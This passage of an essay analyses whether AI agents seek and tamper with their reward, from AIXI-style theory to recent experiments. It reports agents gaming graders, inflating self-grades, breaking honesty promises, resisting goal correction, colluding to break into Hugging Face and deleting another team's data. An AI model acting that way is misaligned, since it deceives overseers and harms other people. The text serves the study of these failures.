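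Hibbard's agent leaves the camera alone because it needs the information. Hibbard points out an exception for deterministic worlds. If the lamp followed a fixed pattern, the agent could learn it and would then lose nothing by faking the picture. When the world involves chance, old information becomes less reliable over time. In his other example, the world runs through a repeating cycle with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step, so after 69 steps without looking, the chance that no slip has occurred is only about 50 per cent.

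The need for information could also cause problems. Hibbard suggests that model-based utility may motivate agents to increase their ability to observe the world. The lamp agent would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching off its camera, even though it has no reward channel to defend.

Hibbard gives examples but no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world behind its sensors, and not on the delusion. But it adds that defining utility over states doesn't guarantee this. A reward register is also part of the physical world, so a utility function over states can still assign high utility to a high number in the register.

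### Pointing at something the agent has yet to learn

Someone has to tell the agent which part of its model represents the lamp, but the agent has no model until it has learned something. For chess, programmers can write the model in advance and define utility in terms of it. Hibbard says they can't define a model-based utility if they know nothing about the environment. The physical world falls between these cases, because programmers know that it contains people, buildings and businesses. They can describe these in words, pictures or recordings for the agent to match to its model later.

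Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent begins with a training objective that makes it learn about the world. Once its model predicts well enough, software searches the model for something that fits the description of John Smith, and for something in him that fits the description of health. The agent starts to pursue its real objective only after this search succeeds. Hibbard assumes that the matching software exists and doesn't say how it would work. If the software finds nothing that fits, the agent fails or keeps learning. The match may also change as the model changes.

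Matching the designer's phrase to the wrong thing is more dangerous than failing to match it at all. In the box-and-camera example, a designer might ask for a high "number on the box". The software could match that phrase to the box or to the camera's image of it, because both show the same number throughout training. If it picks the image, the agent has the same reason as AIXI to hold a piece of paper in front of the lens.

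If it picks the box, though, Hibbard's agent has an advantage over AIXI. An AIXI that begins with the distal hypothesis can abandon it after holding the paper up to the camera once, because the reward follows the image rather than the number on the box. Hibbard's agent receives no reward that could count as evidence against the match. If it held up the paper, it would learn that the camera is easy to fool, but it would still want a high number on the box. The designers have to get the match right and keep it right as the agent's model changes, but the agent has no incentive to undo it.

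The box would be hard to find in AIXI's own mixture, because some of the programs in it predict the camera image without representing a box. Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* concedes that any learned model is an approximation, so a utility computed from it only approximates what the designers meant.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

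Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with its inputs, because a remedy for one can fail to fix the other. They illustrate reward function tampering with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on one tile corrects it when the agent passes. The agent can also step on two other tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

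The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to score every imagined future with the reward function the agent has now. At step k, the objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

S is the state of the world and Θ is the setting of the reward function. On the left, a plan that improves the setting at step 5 gets the improved rewards from then on. On the right, all rewards are calculated using the setting at step k, so the plan gains nothing by changing it. Hibbard proves that agents that can rewrite themselves similarly keep their utility functions under certain assumptions, including that they change only for a strict improvement.

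This leaves open how the agent responds to the user's correction, which also changes the setting:

| Agent | User and switches | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and foresees that a correction would change its later choices | Avoids both | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and plans as if that function would always guide it | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches | Diamonds |

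The agent in the middle row doesn't seek easier rewards, but it protects its mistaken goal from correction by the user. The agent in the last row accepts the correction because its plans ignore the possibility of one. This design isn't always better, since the agent also won't protect a good reward function from accidents. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

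Judging plans by the current reward function does not prevent false inputs, such as the photograph taped over the lens. In another version of the grid, the agent sees four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area, so the best plan is to fill the view with fakes and walk to the goal area.

To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's beliefs. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs. One model might use (0.9, 0.1) to store 90 per cent confidence that a diamond has arrived, and another might use (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number as the probability of arrival would encourage opposite behaviour in the two cases.

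Michael Cohen objects that an agent judging plans by its current reward function would still have reason to gain power, perhaps by creating helper agents, and to make sure it receives the observations the function scores highest. In his view, the proposed remedy needs a known environment, so people would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. He also thinks that tampering with the function itself is an imaginary problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent given its reward function by its designers has no need to model the function as part of the world, and so won't consider changing it.

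Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn its own model instead of requiring a handwritten one, as long as the reward function can determine progress on the task from that model. But they leave the question of how to build such a function to future experiments, just as Hibbard leaves out the matching software. Cohen's objection therefore doesn't refute the design, but it is a good reason not to rely on the design until someone can reliably find the diamonds in a learned model.

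### AIXI with any utility function

In work on value under ignorance published in December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards in AIXI with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts, so the environment no longer needs to send rewards. The agent uses the same universal mixture as AIXI and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Ordinary AIXI is a special case, and the framework also covers knowledge-seeking agents.

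Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means events far enough in the future can make only a negligible difference to utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. An earlier proposal, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, also lets the agent look infinitely far ahead, and replaces the maximum in the formula with a supremum, a value that policies may approach without reaching. Wyeth and Hutter show that continuity guarantees a policy that reaches the supremum.

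The designer must also choose how to value a history that ends. AIXI assigns a reward of 0 to every step after the end. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before that reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking the safe action has an expected value of 1 and always taking the risky one has an expected value of 2/3, so the agent takes the safe action.

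They suggest that the missing probability might instead represent ignorance about what comes next, in which case a cautious agent assumes the worst continuation. The lowest possible reward in this example is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, which reverses the agent's choice. The two interpretations are equivalent for ordinary AIXI when the lowest possible reward is 0.

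Wyeth and Hutter leave the user to supply the utility function, and their conditions don't distinguish a good objective from a bad one. For example, a utility function that gives a discounted score for every step in which the camera shows a happy puppy meets the conditions, but an agent maximising it would still tape a photograph over the lens. Histories include actions, so the designer could subtract points for taping up the photograph, but would have to anticipate every other trick too. The framework removes one target for tampering because it doesn't need a reward register, but it doesn't provide a way to write an objective that refers to the puppy itself.

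### Maximising less aggressively

A designer who can't write a trustworthy objective might instead change how hard the agent pursues it. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst plausible case, so it leaves the reward channel alone as long as one plausible model predicts that tampering would go badly.

How long this lasts depends on where the designers set the cut-off for plausibility. Suppose the agent discards any model with less than a thousandth of the leading model's weight. The judge's single typing mistake in the earlier example shifted the odds by a factor of at least 2,700. If the two models had started with equal weight, that mistake would be enough for the agent to discard the one in which reward follows the judge's opinion. A low enough cut-off would keep that model, but it would also keep a larger number of far-fetched models which predict that honest work leads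 to disaster.

A quantiliser also limits maximisation, by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a base policy, such as an imitation of a person, might do. If the fraction is 1 per cent, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the imitated person would seize the reward channel in one decision out of a million, the quantiliser would do so in at most one out of 10,000. This limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that faced 10,000 independent decisions at that rate would have about a 63 per cent chance of seizing the channel at least once.

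Cohen considers quantilisers promising but worries that they may greatly limit what an agent can do. He also notes that an imitator's predictions of how a person would respond may be uncertain in an unfamiliar situation, so it may give some probability to many messages. If it gives a manipulative message a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantiliser that samples from the top 1 per cent could send that message one time in ten.

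## Whether the argument applies to trained AI systems

AIXI seeks reward by definition, because its formula picks whichever action has the highest expected reward. Nobody writes such a formula for a language model. Developers start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They train it to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to shift the weights towards outputs that score well. The result is a policy, and none of its code states what it is trying to achieve. Three things that AIXI has by definition therefore need evidence in a trained system:

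| | AIXI | A trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses about where reward comes from | Every computable one, from the start | Whatever its training has led it to represent |
| Plans it considers | Every sequence of actions | Those that its own computation happens to produce |
| Objective | Total future reward | Unknown, and possibly several at once |

### What a reward does to a network

REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, changes the weights θ after an action by

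$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the recent average reward, η is a small step size, and π is the probability the network gave action a in situation s. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ makes that action more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations if the reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. R affects only the size and sign of the change, so the network does not need to receive R as an input or represent it.

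In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues from this mechanism that reward shapes a network's habits without becoming its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the presses strengthen those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the changes to its network. Turner thinks it still has no reason to press the button, because no reward has strengthened a choice it made in order to get the button pressed.

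A trained network also tries far fewer plans than AIXI evaluates. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button itself at each decision. Over 10,000 training decisions, the chance that it ever does so is about 1 per cent. If it never does, no update directly rewards pressing. AIXI would have evaluated the same plan before its first action. The claim that the agent compares every possible sequence of actions is therefore false for a trained network, although a network that reasons in words may still think of a plan it has never tried.

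Turner expects a robot that thinks of pressing its own reward button to reject the idea. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, leaving the rubbish on the floor. It resembles the agents that judge every plan by their current reward function. But the robot must first come to care about clearing up rubbish. Turner accepts that an accidental press early in training would make further presses more likely, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

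Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes but didn't produce people who care above all about spreading their genes. Here the tie between μ-dist and μ-prox is in the training process rather than the agent's beliefs, because training can't distinguish between two networks that earn the same rewards.

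In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. These methods adjust a policy directly, without planning in a learned model of the world. Other methods can behave differently. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes value backwards from rewarding situations to those that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's current location in the table, and the agent would set off to get the drug. Turner thinks that real agents never explore widely enough for this result to apply to them. He agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and seize its reward, but he knows of no trained system that approaches AIXI as it improves.

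His essay also describes how a network could become a reward optimiser. If it is already computing something like "this will be rewarding" when the reward arrives, the update strengthens that computation too. Training on many kinds of task might favour this, since thinking about reward helps with both mazes and sonnets, while thinking about walls helps only with mazes. Turner said he hadn't yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. That gap matters a great deal now, because such a model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and test suites before its first reinforcement update, which makes thoughts about reward much less rare than the robot's thoughts about its button.

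### Modelling reward without wanting it

Michael Cohen replies that in some tasks no policy can do well without pursuing reward deliberately. In his example of unfamiliar video games, he sees no difference between finding out what earns points in order to do more of it and trying to maximise reward. Once a network has learned to do this in games, he expects it to consider the same approach elsewhere and find that it works there too. He grants that an agent that only tries to win at chess could collect reward at a superhuman rate without considering where reward comes from. He agrees with his critics that an agent will consider the distal hypothesis, but thinks they are wrong to conclude that it will consider nothing else.

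The critics point out that people learn from reward signals in the brain, yet most don't organise their lives around maximising them. Cohen answers that evolution gave people many of their desires directly, so people are poor evidence about a machine that learned everything from reward. Teenagers, for example, feel attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded the attraction. A defender of the critics objected that the critics' theory does include inborn reward circuits. Cohen's point is sound for an agent that starts from random weights. But a language model, like a person, doesn't learn everything from reward, because it picks up many patterns of behaviour from human text before it receives any.

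The critics mainly answer that an agent can model reward without wanting it. A monk may refuse a narcotic precisely because he knows it would feel better than any meditation and make him want more of it. An agent might also pursue a high score in a game because it enjoys games or likes to compete. Cohen thinks such deeper reasons make no difference to his argument, just as one wouldn't need to know why Edward Snowden was trying to enter the White House to predict his arrest.

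But the reasons do matter once the agent can change the score directly. Here are three invented agents that play a new game in the same way:

| Why the agent pursues points | What it does in the game | What it does if it can edit the score |
|---|---|---|
| Points are its goal | Finds out what scores and does it | Sets the score to the maximum |
| Points show what its designers want | The same | Leaves the score alone, because a forged score shows nothing |
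| It wants to play well | The same | Leaves the score alone, because editing isn't playing |

Cohen's argument is a good reason to expect that a capable agent will model the source of its reward. It doesn't show which of these three agents training would produce, because all three earn the same reward as long as none of them can cheat. When cheating does work during training, the first agent earns more than the other two, so reinforcement learning favours it. Which one training produces therefore depends partly on how often graders make mistakes that a model can exploit.

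An agent that doesn't want reward might still take over its reward button. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change its values. Such an AI would be defending a goal other than reward, so it would have no reason to press the button forever, but its operators would still have lost control of the reward channel.

### A bear that takes the fish

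Bengio and colleagues apply the argument to trained systems by treating reward tampering as a way of generalising from past rewards. They compare an AI to a bear cub that learns tricks because its trainer gives it fish. The grown bear realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and loses interest in the tricks. An AI that understood computers could similarly notice that every success in training ended with a high number in a certain memory location. Writing that number directly would have worked in every past task and would work in every future one.

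They call this the uniquely correct way for the AI to generalise, and argue that it could occur to an AI that had never tampered during training. The AI would need to know a good deal about computing and machine learning, which they think is likely because AI companies are trying to build systems that can do AI research. Even if a model receives no rewards after its training ends, they say, it goes on acting to maximise the rewards that its training led it to expect.

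The analogy assumes that the system being trained already wants the reward, which is the point in dispute. The bear was hungry before anyone trained it, and the fish were useful for training only because it already wanted them. A network does not want high numbers when training begins, and Turner asks whether training makes it want them. Tampering is the right choice for an agent that wants long-term reward, so the conclusion follows for what Bengio and colleagues call a "reward-motivated agent". Their argument supports the prediction that such an agent could work out how to tamper without having practised, but it gives much less reason to think that training on reward produces such an agent.

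### Whether training leads towards AIXI

Some AIXI researchers expect trained systems to grow more like it. Wyeth argues that the theory has described modern AI better than its critics expected. A pretrained network is close to a predictor whose probabilities anyone can read but whose workings are mostly opaque, and developers then improve it with an explicit reward. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining on internet text approximates universal prediction within limited resources, and gets closer with scale. This supports the part of the argument about accurate prediction. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning also teaches models to plan, and Wyeth concedes that it produces behaviour without revealing an explicit plan.

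Wyeth's case for a reward objective is based on how companies may train future models. Today's models don't receive rewards as they run. But companies want models that work on tasks for weeks and keep learning as they work, which would probably mean many reward-based updates during a single task. A capable model could tell from these updates how well it was doing, and developers might find it useful to show the model its rewards. Reward would then be part of what the model perceives, as it is for AIXI.

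He sees three ways in which such a system might still not pursue reward:

- Once the system is in use, rewards may no longer change its weights in the way they did in training, so whatever it learned to pursue may no longer make sense.
- A much more intelligent system might reflect on its situation and stop caring about reward.
- The system might have pursued a substitute all along, one that matched reward until conditions changed.

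After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth takes the last two less seriously than he used to. Training reinforces a model for earning reward and almost nothing else, across a very wide range of tasks and several changes of conditions. He asks why the model's pursuit of reward shouldn't carry over to a new situation if its skills do.

In a well-known experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, an agent learned to collect a coin at the end of each level of a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It could still find its way through the level, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. Training corrects a missing skill because lacking the skill lowers reward, but it doesn't correct a substitute goal that earns full reward throughout training. There is therefore less reason to expect goals to carry over to new situations than skills. Training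 on a wider range of tasks would rule out many substitute goals, as Wyeth's argument requires, but nobody knows how wide the range would need to be.

Wyeth is also one of the people behind AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that announced its launch in July 2026. It plans to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, and to turn cautious variants of AIXI into safeguards for real models. Its founders believe that agents which keep learning by reinforcement over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They say that this claim needs more rigour, and list four open questions:

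- How should a model of such an agent represent its reasoning about itself as it improves?
- How do limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses?
- How should an ideal predictor deal with the probability that Solomonoff induction leaves unassigned?
- Are there better ideal predictors than Solomonoff induction?

None of these addresses whether a trained agent adopts reward as its goal, which Turner disputes. Wyeth also has a more modest fallback position, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no trained system ever converged on AIXI.

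The first reader to comment on the announcement found it plausible that mathematicians could define a series of agents that converge to AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that systems trained by popular methods do. Developers use reward to signal what they want, and a learner that disregards the signal and takes control of the reward channel is no use to them. The reader thought that companies had settled on pretraining, short episodes and a fairly secure reward channel partly because this combination conveys what developers want, and that they would abandon it only for something that did so equally well. This is a good reason to expect developers to reject methods that produce obvious tampering. They are less likely to reject a method that produces an agent that behaves well until it can tamper safely, because they would see nothing wrong.

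A member of AIXI Labs wrote that the organisation won't advocate using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would, if anything, advocate against it.

### Models that mark their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control of their reward. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

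When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the external score of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When the external score set the reward, both were about 0.20. The gap between self-grade and external score reached about 0.92 when the self-grade set the reward, compared with about 0.55 when it didn't. Only the difference, about 0.37, comes from control of the reward. The rest reflects existing overconfidence or the scoring method, which counts words shared with a reference summary and gives even good summaries well under 1. Inflation was smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right.

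The experiment confirms that a trained model will exploit a reward channel if it has easy access to one and tampering brings more reward than doing the task. Africa and Ting prove that awarding oneself full marks is then the best policy even for an agent that counts only its current reward, so the result requires no long-term planning. It also requires no hypothesis about where reward comes from. The models had to output a grade in every round, and REINFORCE made high grades more likely because they brought high rewards. Turner's account predicts this habit. In the third condition, good summaries brought no reward, so the models did not give up a rewarded task in order to cheat.

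### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests more directly whether training makes models pursue reward. A model that seeks its grader's approval usually acts like one that follows its developers' intentions, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by further training two copies of it on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers used training instead of stating these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

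They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
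|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its word when it believed that the grader wanted the task done, and usually left the task undone when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. This behaviour comes close to meeting Turner's test for a reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues also varied trivial coding-style choices across 14 evaluations, and the model's tendency to side with the grader again rose on average during training. Its response to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

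This is the most direct evidence from trained models on the claim that the agent does whatever brings the most reward. It counts against the view that reward almost never becomes a target, at least for language models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. But following a grader's preferences falls far short of taking over the system that delivers the scores. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the situation, and their method doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. The versions they tested also hadn't had the safety training that companies normally give a model before release.

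### A break-in to learn how a test was scored

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted a general way to get a passing mark from the automated scorer, and their main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

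These agents plainly considered how their scores were produced and searched for ways to influence the process, which bears on the claims about hypotheses and plans. The argument about AIXI starts from accurate prediction, but these agents didn't need an accurate model to become dangerous. They believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues say this belief was mistaken, yet it led to a real attack.

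The agents' objective looks less like AIXI's. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent that maximised its own score would do this only if it expected to gain from it. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues infer these motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete.

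The attack is also not evidence of universal induction or long-term planning. A language model can learn from human-written text that a test has a scorer and that the scorer might be fooled. The collective effort lasted several days, and its known aim was to pass the evaluation. METR (2026) had reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely used deception or overstepped their instructions to complete the tasks or appear to do so. Outside artificial scenarios, though, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that wanted to control its reward channel for decades would have a reason to seek such power, so that part of the argument still lacks evidence.

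Copying may account for some of what happened on the message board. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. On a new problem with no record of other agents' work, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32 per cent among those that hadn't.

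Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". An agent that aimed only for acceptance should avoid a method that has just failed, unless it treats the label as unreliable. The label made some difference, since nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted". But the results fit a mixture of score-seeking and imitation better than AIXI, which would copy a cheat only if doing so raised its expected reward.

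### How much cheating varies between models

Cheating to pass a test is common among advanced models but far from uniform. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates below are the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The last comes from Faisal's report and the others from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

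| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures cover more than interference with a reward channel. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was a bad way to do the task, and the agent didn't need to know how it would be scored to do it.

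The spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning leads every capable model to the same pursuit of reward. Three models from one company differ by a factor of almost eight, and the lowest rates are close to zero, so training evidently matters a great deal. A low rate is weaker evidence of why a model behaves well. The patient AI that Bengio and colleagues describe would also avoid cheating in tests where it expected to be caught, so it would get the same score as a model with no interest in cheating. Telling the two apart would take an experiment like the one by Højmark and colleagues, which changes what a model believes its grader rewards and then checks whether its behaviour changes to match.
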